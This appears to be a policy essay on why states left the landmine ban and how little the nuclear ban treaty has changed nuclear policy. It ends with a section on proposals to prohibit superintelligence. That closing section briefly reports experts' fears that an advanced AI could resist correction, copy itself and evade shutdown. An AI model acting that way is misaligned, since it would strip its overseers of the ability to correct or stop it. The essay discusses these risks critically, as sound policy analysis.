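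| **Estonia** | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Repealed its ban on moving mines through its territory |
| **Latvia** | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| **Lithuania** | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to make and buy mines |
| **Finland** | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 |
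| **Poland** | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers |

All five governments blamed Russia. Estonia's notice cited "exceptional circumstances" caused by the war in Ukraine. In an explanation that the United Nations (2025) circulated to the Security Council, Lithuania stressed that Russia had never joined the treaty and had mined Ukraine extensively even though Ukraine was a member. The four defence ministers said they wanted to show that their countries "can use every necessary measure to defend our territory and freedom". UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports that Poland's government complained of a dangerous asymmetry in which one side accepts humanitarian limits and the other does not.

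Russia was already outside the ban when each of the five joined. They were willing to accept that as long as they did not expect to fight Russia, but they later came to think a Russian attack was more likely.

Two of the five had also given up a real military capability. Finland finished destroying one million mines in August 2015, and Poland finished destroying more than one million in April 2016, according to an article republished by ReliefWeb. The selection effect therefore can't fully explain why they joined. Both accepted a military disadvantage in a quieter decade and reversed the decision when that disadvantage grew.

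### Are mines useful on a long border?

Finland's border with Russia runs for about 1,340 kilometres, far more than its army could hold with troops alone. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for a defence research centre in Tallinn, Delval and Rogers (2026) explain that minefields slow attackers, steer them towards ground that the defender's artillery and drones already cover, and frighten soldiers who can't see where the danger is. Their main example is the line of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields, more than 800 kilometres long, that Russia built in southern Ukraine before the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The line did much to stop the offensive.

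But Delval and Rogers discuss landmines in general, and the treaty already lets its members use antivehicle mines. Leaving it gave the five only the right to add antipersonnel mines. These can stop infantry and hinder soldiers who try to clear the antivehicle mines by hand. That is a real advantage, but its size can't be judged from the Russian line, because the two kinds of mine were mixed with each other and with the other defenses.

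Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million antipersonnel mines on its border at the start of the invasion and that they had greatly delayed the Russians. The number is hard to believe, since Ukraine's declared stockpile before the war was about 3.3 million. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, complained that nobody had produced any data during Poland's withdrawal to show that these mines had stopped Russian troops. Kluzik-Rostkowska also argued that in a war there would be antipersonnel mines on Polish soil anyway, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

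A country that mines its own border endangers its own people and has to clear the land afterwards. A European Leadership Network article argues that this harm will far outweigh any marginal military advantage. It adds that the five countries had hardly discussed in public where they would lay mines, and had not discussed at all how they would mark and fence them. Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe* warns of a danger particular to Poland, where mines could kill or injure refugees and migrants crossing the eastern border on foot.

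The governments say they will store the mines and lay them only if war comes. This is explicit in the plans for the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of fortifications up to 50 kilometres deep, and Finland's armed forces have promised to map every minefield and plan its removal. This approach would prevent most of the harm in peacetime. When Poland left the treaty, however, Counter-IED Report noted Tusk's aim of being able to mine the border within 48 hours. That aim is harder to reconcile with the approach, because troops working at that speed would have little time to record and fence the mines they lay.

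Delval and Rogers also see value in the announcements, because they show Moscow that the border states are ready to fight. If that is right, it is a reason to leave the treaty publicly, but it isn't evidence that mines would work. Based on what the five states have published, antipersonnel mines would probably help a defender somewhat, but nobody outside their defence ministries can say how much.

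### The return of the mine factories

Poland's order is much larger than the stockpile it destroyed. Poland's borders with Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad total about 630 kilometres, so 15 million mines would come to roughly 24 per metre. The *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as quoted by Common Dreams, expected production to begin as early as the end of 2026. The German broadcaster DW, in a report carried by Último Segundo, names the state-owned company Belma as the manufacturer.

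Polish officials have also talked of selling mines to allies, according to The National. Most of those allies still belong to the treaty, so they could not accept them. The most likely buyers are the other four states that left, along with Ukraine, which would break its obligations by accepting the mines.

Aleksandra Zielińska of the campaign group WeMove Europe told Portal Obronny that Lithuania has started talks with Poland and Ukraine about making mines. She also cited reports that Latvia wants to buy mines with money from an EU defence fund, although the type is unknown and the treaty may allow it. Estonia has gone the least far. Human Rights Watch says Finland, Latvia and Lithuania intend to develop or acquire antipersonnel mines, but does not include Estonia.

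### Why Ukraine could not leave

Under Article 20 of the mine ban treaty, a member that wants to leave must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the member is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*.

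A government that gave notice of withdrawal in peacetime and was invaded five months later would have to fight the whole war under the ban. This stops members from leaving the treaty when they most want mines, but it also gives a nervous member a reason to leave before it knows whether it will need them. Delval and Rogers think this helps explain the five exits. The governments had watched the war in Ukraine and left while they still lawfully could.

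President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines. A withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, so the government soon chose to suspend the treaty instead. Parliament voted, with 299 deputies in favour, for a suspension lasting until Russia's aggression stops completely (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). The law went from introduction to signature within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Ukraine's notice, which the United Nations (2025) passed on to other members, dated the decision 17 July.

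Ukraine had already broken the ban by then. Human Rights Watch accused it in 2022 of scattering mines by rocket. Since the suspension, it has made and acquired new mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones. It uses far fewer mines than Russia, but the treaty forbids any use.

The legal case for Ukraine's suspension of the ban rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article lets a state end or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed what the treaty requires of it. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, said that the country could not have foreseen Russia's war when it joined and that the ban now limited its right to defend itself.

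This argument is weak. Delval and Rogers, who are sympathetic to Ukraine's position, point out that the treaty's whole purpose is to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. Under Article 20, a member at war that wants to leave remains bound, so the drafters plainly foresaw the situation. The right of self-defence lets a state fight back, but doesn't exempt it from the rules on how it may fight.

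Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains that Ukraine also cannot treat Russia's use of mines as a breach that frees it from its own promise, because Russia never joined the treaty. In most treaties between two rivals, one side's violation gives the other a way out. A ban without the major powers gives its members no such exit, whatever those powers do. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine could not stay bound by conditions when its enemy had no restrictions. His complaint is much stronger morally than the argument from Article 62.

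Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine, they declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Beyond that, they only asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them. Another member could try to sue Ukraine, but it would first have to show that any member may sue over a violation that has not harmed it directly.

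### What leaving cost

If stigma keeps members in a treaty, leaving should have serious consequences. So far the five states leaving the Mine Ban Treaty have faced very few. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the December meeting expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, protested that this was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. Canada, which had started the Ottawa process and now leads NATO's forces in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them.

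In June 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged the five countries to rejoin quickly, according to Diena.lt's *JT*, but none has done so. Members that rely on the five to help defend Europe have little reason to punish them, and members elsewhere have little power to do so.

The way the five countries left reflects better on the treaty. They gave notice, waited six months and explained themselves rather than cheating, and they promised to respect the general laws of war. Even Ukraine, which did cheat, looked for a legal excuse. Governments that thought the ban no longer mattered would not have bothered, although this makes little difference to the people who may live beside the new minefields.

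### The states that joined or stayed

Three countries joined the treaty while the five were leaving. Two of them were the Marshall Islands, which on 12 March 2025 became the last of the 1997 signatories to ratify, and Tonga, which acceded on 25 June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal. Both are small Pacific countries with no use for minefields, and the Marshall Islands has no army. Their membership is evidence that the treaty still attracts support, but not that it restrains anyone.

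Lebanon acceded to the treaty on 1 May 2026, during a war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah, and the treaty entered into force for it on 1 November. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Lebanese governments had been interested in joining since the early 2000s but had always cited the security situation as an obstacle. Lebanon joined even though the situation in 2026 was worse than in many of those years.

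Lebanon's decision is not enough to show that no circumstances can justify using antipersonnel mines, although Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) draws that conclusion from it. Lebanon says it has never made or exported these mines, and its army was not planning to hold a border with them. It had nearly 16 square kilometres of mined land at the end of 2024, and explosives left from earlier wars had killed at least 167 people there in ten years. Lebanon's experience with mines is mainly of having to clear them, so it had more to gain from the treaty than Poland did.

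The treaty's president said in a statement published by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention that new ratifications had "counterbalanced" the exits. That is a slight overstatement even in numbers, since membership fell from 164 at the start of 2025 to 162. The new members also came nowhere close to matching the military significance of those that left, because none of the three had an arsenal comparable to those that Finland and Poland once destroyed.

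### Two readings of five exits

A pessimistic reading is that members obey a ban until the weapon becomes valuable to them. A more hopeful reading is that the norm mostly holds, since only five members have left in 27 years and all of them border the same aggressor.

Of the 166 states that belonged to the mine ban treaty in late 2025, 161 stayed, or 97 percent. That figure is encouraging, but most of those states face no enemy that minefields would help them stop, and staying has never required much sacrifice from them. A fairer comparison would include only members that had a strong reason to leave.

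Eight members had a land border with Russia when it invaded Ukraine in 2022: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine. Belarus is Russia's ally, but the other seven had reason to fear it. Five of them have left the treaty, Ukraine claims to have suspended it, and only Norway still accepts the ban. Norway is an unusual case because its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, and it has been one of the treaty's leading supporters since 1997. The pessimistic reading therefore fits six of the seven states for which the ban became a burden.

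Members other than Russia's neighbours have also faced danger. Colombia has fought guerrillas for as long as it has belonged to the treaty, and its army gave up its mines and did not go back to them. But an army has less use for minefields in a guerrilla war than in an invasion. The 2025 border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, is a closer parallel. Reports of new mines there remain unconfirmed, Cambodia denies laying any, and neither country has left the treaty. However, neither feared for its survival the way the Baltic states do.

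Both readings allow that a strong enough threat will make a member abandon the ban, but they differ on how strong it has to be. The evidence so far suggests that members can keep to the ban through a guerrilla war or a border clash, but usually don't when they face possible invasion by a much larger neighbour that lays mines freely.

If the five countries rejoin after Russia becomes less dangerous, that would fit either reading, because mines would have lost their value again. Another decade of membership by countries without enemies would not help decide between the readings either.

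The next members to face a serious risk of invasion will be a better test, particularly outside Russia's neighbourhood. If most of them stay in the treaty and don't lay mines, the five exits will look like an exception. The exits will also look like an exception if the five hold back while the threat lasts, for example if Finland cancels its order or Latvia decides that antivehicle mines are enough. Ukraine may be the hardest test. After a ceasefire, it would still face Russia across the line but would no longer be fighting, and it would have to choose between destroying its mines and giving notice to leave.

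Simone Wisotzki, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, told DW that the European states had set a dangerous precedent, which other members could follow in an extreme situation of their own. If members began to leave without facing anything like the Russian threat, neither reading would be right, and it would mean that the exits had made the weapon acceptable again.

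## Has the nuclear ban moved nuclear-armed states or their allies?

Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, the TPNW has no member that gave up the weapon in order to join. South Africa and Kazakhstan are members, but they got rid of their weapons in the 1990s or earlier. As of December 2026 the treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or ratified it.

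No umbrella state has signed either. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* counts 33: the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own, plus Australia, Japan, South Korea and Belarus. Belarus relies on Russia's nuclear weapons, and the others rely on those of the United States. An alliance with the United States does not in itself prevent a state from joining the TPNW. The Philippines and Thailand are both American treaty allies and parties to the TPNW, but neither bases its defence on American nuclear weapons.

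Membership is growing slowly. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, but more than nine years later 75 are bound by it. Ghana was the only state to ratify in 2025. In March 2026, Norwegian People's Aid thought further progress was likely that year because Colombia, Djibouti, Mozambique and Zimbabwe were reportedly close to ratifying, but by December the number of parties had risen by just one. The organization points out that the TPNW has gained members about as fast as the NPT and the ban on biological weapons had at the same age. However, major nuclear powers belonged to both of those treaties from the start.

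Norwegian People's Aid supports the ban, but its data clearly show the selection effect. It assesses every country's conduct against the TPNW's prohibitions, including countries that haven't joined. In 2025, all 99 parties and signatories complied, as did 53 of the 56 other states that don't rely on nuclear weapons. All 42 nuclear-armed and umbrella states did not comply. Whether a country relies on nuclear weapons therefore predicts its compliance almost perfectly, and knowing whether it has joined the treaty adds almost nothing to the prediction.

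Sweden has come closest to testing the TPNW in the way Russia's neighbours tested the Mine Ban Treaty. It voted for the nuclear ban in 2017, decided not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It now votes against the treaty at the UN.

Some nuclear-armed states have also become less friendly to the ban. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea did not oppose starting negotiations in 2016, but in 2025 all nine nuclear-armed states voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution urging countries to join. This may not be a real change of mind, since tolerating talks is easier than endorsing the resulting treaty, but it isn't movement towards the treaty either.

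### The first Review Conference

The TPNW's members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach than in the older disarmament forums because the states most likely to object were absent.

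The most concrete result concerned people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. The members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with governments and organizations offering help, according to the Associated Press report *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). After years of discussion, they still did not agree on a trust fund to pay for longer-term assistance and clean-up, and left it to a special committee.

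The treaty's verification rules are also unfinished. Two months before the conference, the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki wrote in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026) that members were still discussing how to check that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed, which body would do it, and with what technology. The delay has made no practical difference so far because no such state is about to join, but critics complained in 2017 that the treaty left this problem for later, and that criticism is still fair.

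In the declaration, the members rejected nuclear deterrence as a mistaken idea that creates unacceptable risks and threatens everyone's survival, according to Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency. They also promised to strengthen "constructive dialogue" with nuclear-armed states and asked those states to keep their weapons under human control as they bring AI into command and early-warning systems. They will next meet in New York in the last week of November 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

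Besides the members and signatories, 46 countries came as observers. The Associated Press puts the total for the three groups at almost 150 countries. That probably includes some members that sent nobody, since only 55 of the 73 parties attended the previous meeting, in March 2025. Japan and the NATO members stayed away, which matters more than the number of observers who came.

Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told journalists that the conference had nevertheless influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and during the conference France moved to widen compensation for victims of its tests, a step ICAN describes as a vote in the National Assembly. The timing makes some influence plausible, but British veterans had campaigned for decades and France has had a compensation law since 2010, so both governments had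 reasons to act that were unrelated to the TPNW. If the ban did contribute, it advanced one of its purposes, better treatment of victims, but these steps did not require either government to give up any warheads.

### More usable warheads than in 2017

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, 144 fewer than a year earlier. The whole fall came from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. But the number available for military use has risen every year since 2017, from a low of 9,272 to about 9,745 now.

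| | Warheads available for use, early 2026 | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | 4,400 | Growing |
| **United States** | 3,700 | Stable, with plans to increase |
| **China** | 620 | Growing |
| **France** | 290 | Increase announced in March 2026 |
| **United Kingdom** | 225 | Ceiling raised in 2021; no public sign of growth yet |
| **India** | 190 | Growing |
| **Pakistan** | 170 | Growing |
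| **Israel** | 90 | Stable |
| **North Korea** | 60 | Growing |

These figures are estimates from Norwegian People's Aid and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has estimated nuclear forces for decades. Such estimates are getting harder to make because Britain has stopped disclosing how many warheads it deploys, and France announced in March 2026 that it would no longer publish an exact total.

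The low point came in the year governments adopted the TPNW, but that timing doesn't show that the treaty caused the rise. Most of the rise came from China, which has added around 350 warheads since 2017, when the Federation of American Scientists put its stockpile at about 270. The net increase for the whole world was 473. China has been building up mainly because of its rivalry with the United States, and would probably have done so without the ban. The figures do show that the treaty has not started a general decline.

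They also bear on Harries's worry that the ban would disarm the democracies while Russia and China carried on. Russia and China have carried on, but the democracies haven't disarmed either. Britain raised its warhead ceiling less than two months after the TPNW entered into force, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades. Both governments went ahead even though campaigners were free to protest.

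New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The president of the UN General Assembly told the Review Conference that strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

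The TPNW didn't cause New START to expire, since Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 during the confrontation over Ukraine. But the expiry was a chance for stigma to influence both governments. If Washington and Moscow had felt much pressure to look responsible about nuclear weapons, keeping an existing limit would have been one of the easiest ways to do so.

Norwegian People's Aid judges that the nuclear-armed and umbrella states are placing more value on nuclear weapons than before. Russia has added new types of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and North Korea has worked on smaller ones for battlefield use. On Norwegian People's Aid's strict reading of the TPNW, no government threatened to use nuclear weapons in 2025, although there was plenty of aggressive talk. No country is known to have tested one since North Korea did in September 2017, but the other eight nuclear-armed states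 had already stopped by 1998, so the TPNW can't explain much of this restraint.

### What leaders say about the weapons

Supporters of the ban have better evidence in what governments say. In June 2022 the TPNW's members condemned "any and all" nuclear threats. Five months later in Bali, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners claimed some credit for the wording, and they may deserve it. But Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, so other governments would have had good reason to object without the ban.

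*Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion article in Global Issues, reports that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xi went further in his opening remarks, calling for nuclear weapons to be completely banned and destroyed. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the statement about nuclear war in 1985, and Xi had used similar language about banning nuclear weapons in Geneva in January 2017, before negotiations on the TPNW began. China's stockpile has more than doubled since that speech.

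The NPT negotiations offer a smaller sign of movement. The treaty's members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that the last draft still mentioned the TPNW, even though negotiators had removed several stronger passages on disarmament. The reference's survival is notable because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had denounced the TPNW in 2018 as a danger to the NPT, and any of them could have objected, though the wording may have been too bland for anyone to contest.

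Finnemore and Sikkink's account predicts all of this at an early stage, when governments change how they talk before they change how they act. But nuclear-armed states have talked this way for decades while keeping their arsenals. Pious language about nuclear weapons was already normal before the ban, which was not true of landmines in the early 1990s, so more of it is weak evidence that stigma is growing.

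### Allies that came to watch and then stopped

Umbrella states ought to be easier to influence than nuclear-armed ones. Most are democracies, many have a long history of anti-nuclear protest, and they could loosen their ties to nuclear weapons without giving up any of their own. They can also attend the TPNW's meetings as observers without taking on any legal duty.

The nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) drew some NATO members to its meetings as observers, but only for a while. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022, as did Finland and Sweden, which had applied to join NATO the month before. Belgium, Germany and Norway returned for the second in late 2023. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that all three stayed away from the third in March 2025, and that Albania was the only NATO member to attend and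 left after the first day. Norwegian People's Aid counts no NATO members at that meeting. No NATO members observed the Review Conference in 2026.

A NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the alliance's members had consulted each other and decided to skip the TPNW's 2025 meeting. This was a bad outcome for the treaty's supporters. When governments had to choose, they all put looking reliable to their allies ahead of looking cooperative to the TPNW's members. The boycott could also suggest that NATO considers the treaty relevant, since it would have little reason to coordinate one otherwise.

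**Germany** shows how little observing had meant. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to observe the treaty's meetings, and did so twice. But in March 2022, three months before the Vienna meeting, it decided to buy American F-35 aircraft so that the German air force could go on carrying the American nuclear bombs stored in Germany, an arrangement the treaty's supporters wanted to end.

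Its successor has been blunter, telling the 2026 NPT conference that Germany had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the EU. The statement is quoted in German by IALANA (2026), a lawyers' association opposed to nuclear arms. ICAN's German branch complained that the government was managing the status quo and had brought no new disarmament initiative.

Norway did more than any other NATO member to start the process leading to the TPNW, by hosting the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013. After a change of government, it voted against opening negotiations in 2016. A later government observed the treaty's first two meetings, then stopped attending. Norway thus moved away from the process in the 13 years after the conference, although its officials had probably heard the humanitarian argument as often as almost any other country's.

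Australia is the treaty supporters' best example of a US ally changing its position. In 2018 the Australian Labor Party resolved to sign and ratify the treaty in government, subject to conditions on verification, how the ban would fit with the NPT, and wider support. Labor won office in May 2022, and that October Australia abstained on the annual UN resolution on the treaty after years of voting against it. In response, the US embassy in Canberra warned that the treaty would not allow the United States to keep protecting Australia with nuclear weapons. Australia still continued to observe the treaty's meetings, and the United Nations (2025) lists it among the 31 observers at the March 2025 meeting, which NATO members skipped.

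More than four years after the election, however, Australia has not signed the ban treaty. After the NPT conference failed in 2026, its foreign ministry again called the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and described Australia's support for it as "steadfast" (DFAT, 2026). Campaigners still argue that Australia doesn't have to be complicit, as in *Nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals instead of disarming* (The Conversation, 2026). The ban treaty probably did change Australia's vote, because no one has suggested another reason for it, but it has not changed Australia's alliance.

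**Japan** has stayed away from recent meetings on the ban, although it should be unusually open to the ban as the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks in war. After Nihon Hidankyo, the organization of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, campaigners pressed the government to observe the next meeting, but it did not attend. On 24 November 2026, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced that Japan would also miss the Review Conference (*Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). Survivors, the mayors of both cities and opposition legislators still went to New York, and Mabhongo politely described Japan's presence there as sufficient.

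Japan's government is also reconsidering one of its own nuclear restraints. Since 1967 Japan has promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet is now considering an explicit emergency exception to the third promise. If the cabinet adopts it, Japan will have loosened its own nuclear taboo within ten years of the TPNW, which was meant to strengthen such taboos everywhere.

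No ally has removed the foreign nuclear weapons on its territory either. When governments adopted the TPNW, five countries hosted American weapons: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Norwegian People's Aid now lists seven hosts, having added Britain and Belarus. Russia says it has deployed warheads in Belarus, and satellite images show what looks like a storage site there, but no outside observer has confirmed that the warheads arrived. Many umbrella states have also taken a larger part in exercises for nuclear strikes since 2022. Discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons has increased in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, even though all four promised in the NPT never to do so.

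### Fewer investors, but not less money

PAX, a Dutch peace organization, and ICAN regularly study who finances the two dozen or so companies that they identify as nuclear weapon producers. Their series is called *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. The number of banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers with substantial investments fell in each of the three editions after 2021:

| Edition | Financial institutions | Total financing |
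|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 338 | About $685 billion |
| **2022** | 306 | About $746 billion |
| **2024** | 287 | About $820 billion |
| **2025** | 260 | About $784 billion |

Almost a quarter of the investors had left by 2025, which is a success for the campaign, but the total invested was higher than in 2021. The remaining investors held more, or their holdings had gained value as military spending and defence share prices rose.

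The totals include shares bought from other investors, which bring a company no money. Loans and newly issued bonds do provide cash, and these fell from about $343 billion in the 2024 edition to $270 billion in the 2025 edition. This is the most encouraging figure for campaigners, but it is hard to interpret. Each edition covers lending over roughly two and a half years, and the total can fall because a large loan drops out of the period or because companies want to borrow less. Most of the firms also make other products. Boeing, for example, sells airliners, and nobody can say what part of a loan to Boeing pays for missiles.

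Some of the divestment came before governments adopted the TPNW in 2017. Norway's state pension fund excluded several makers of nuclear weapon components in 2006. The treaty may have influenced ABP, the large pension fund for Dutch public employees. In January 2018, six months after the adoption, ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapon producers and tobacco companies, worth about €3.3 billion together. Its decision departed from the policy of the Dutch government, which had voted against the treaty and hosts American nuclear bombs.

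Even so, ABP's sale didn't stop any company from making a weapon. Textron stopped making cluster munitions when orders fell, but nuclear weapon producers sell mainly to governments that have committed to decades of new missiles, submarines and bombers. If one bank refuses to lend to such a company, another will probably take the business, because the company's income is unusually secure. Investors have even less influence over the state-owned enterprises that build warheads in Russia, China and North Korea.

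### What people think when they hear the objections

The public in several of these countries supports the ban much more than its government does. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), the political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed a representative sample of 1,333 people in Japan. About 75 percent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 percent were opposed and 7.3 percent were undecided. Most people in every demographic group were in favour.

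A single survey question can overstate support for the treaty, because few respondents have thought about it and it is easy to approve of abolishing nuclear weapons. The researchers therefore included an experiment in the survey. They showed some respondents arguments against joining, or information that put social pressure on them, and compared their answers with those of people who had seen neither. Some of these messages reduced support significantly, but none brought it below half, which means that no single message reduced it by more than about 25 percentage points.

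The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,219 Americans, published in 2022 as *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. Most people who heard no arguments again supported the ban, even though the United States has the second-largest nuclear arsenal. The experiment also tested the kinds of objection that the US government has made since 2017, along with cues about what other people think, and found that such messages could shift support.

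For supporters, the Japanese result is the more encouraging of the two, because the majority held after respondents read the government's case. But respondents in an experiment read one message once. In a real debate about joining, ministers would repeat their objections for months, the United States would probably add warnings like the one it gave Australia, and newspapers would ask what happens if China or North Korea attacks. Campaigners would respond, and the survivors of Hiroshima would be persuasive, so nobody knows where support would end up.

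Majority support for the treaty has made little difference. Japan's government has ignored it at every treaty meeting since 2022, apparently without much political damage. Voters can favour a treaty and still choose a government because of prices, taxes or fear of China. The theory that a ban changes domestic politics depends on people caring enough about nuclear weapons to change their vote or put pressure on a minister. Surveys that ask whether people support the treaty don't measure how much they care.

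### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the TPNW has been in force for less than six years, while governments plan nuclear forces over decades. Britain's parliament voted in July 2016, a year before the treaty was adopted, to build the submarines that will carry its missiles into the second half of this century. Norwegian People's Aid says the treaty's effect will build gradually. Women's suffrage also took decades to spread, and it would have been unreasonable to call it a failure after six years.

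The reply is a good answer to objections based on warhead counts. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the TPNW is working slowly and that it isn't working at all. The chance that no nuclear-armed state would disarm by 2026 is perhaps 95 percent if the treaty is working slowly and close to 100 percent if it isn't working. The fact that none has disarmed should therefore lower this person's confidence that the treaty is working only from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

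Decisions that governments made after the treaty existed are better evidence of its effect than plans made before it. Britain raised its warhead ceiling in 2021, Germany bought nuclear-capable aircraft in 2022 and France announced an increase in its arsenal in 2026. None of them was simply carrying out an old plan. The disappearance of NATO observers from the treaty's meetings is stronger evidence still, because attending is about the easiest thing a government can do for the ban. If stigma were building up, such easy gestures should come first and become more common. Suppose the chance of the observers disappearing was 40 percent if the treaty was working slowly and 80 percent if it wasn't. Someone who had been 50 percent confident that the treaty was working slowly should then be only 33 percent confident. These numbers are invented, and a supporter could argue for others, but it is hard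 to think of plausible ones that would make the disappearance a sign that the treaty is working.

The landmine ban had got much further at the same age. Within six years of its entry into force, nearly every NATO member except the United States had joined. Those countries valued mines less than they value nuclear protection, so the TPNW could be expected to progress more slowly. But accepting that explanation means accepting the critics' main point, that stigma has less effect on a weapon the more its owners value it.

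Supporters can also blame the war in Ukraine, and they are partly right. European governments would have been more willing to attend, and perhaps to do more, if Russia had not invaded. The 2025 boycott followed three years of war and new doubts about whether the United States would defend Europe. In the week of that meeting, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending France's nuclear protection to other European countries. The war does not fully excuse the ban's weakness, though, because a ban that restrains outsiders only when they feel safe will do little in the crises when a nuclear war is most likely to start.

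Supporters who say the treaty needs more time should also say what would change their minds. They could use the November 2028 meeting as a test, when the TPNW will have been in force for almost eight years. If stigma is growing, at least one of several modest changes should have happened by then: a NATO government or Japan returns as an observer, Australia signs, a host country sends its American bombs home or declines to replace the aircraft that carry them, or a producer has to pay noticeably more to borrow. None of these requires a nuclear-armed state to give up anything. If none has happened even though the fighting in Ukraine has stopped, the case for waiting longer will be hard to defend. If the war is still going on, supporters will have a better excuse, and the test will have to wait for a quieter period in Europe.

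## What has been proposed on superintelligence, and by whom

Mines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons had killed people long before governments banned them, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a ban would have to define it in advance. The usual definition is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is much narrower than the US government's use of "Super Intelligence", which since September 2026 has been its name for AI in general.

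The scientists who want superintelligence prohibited include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist. Their main fear is loss of control. Companies train an AI system rather than writing out its goals, so they can't be sure what it will pursue. A system much more capable than people might also be able to stop them from correcting it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown.

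Browne also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has made a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence. This is a good reason for caution, although an unknown risk isn't necessarily a large one. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Other researchers think the danger is smaller or further off.

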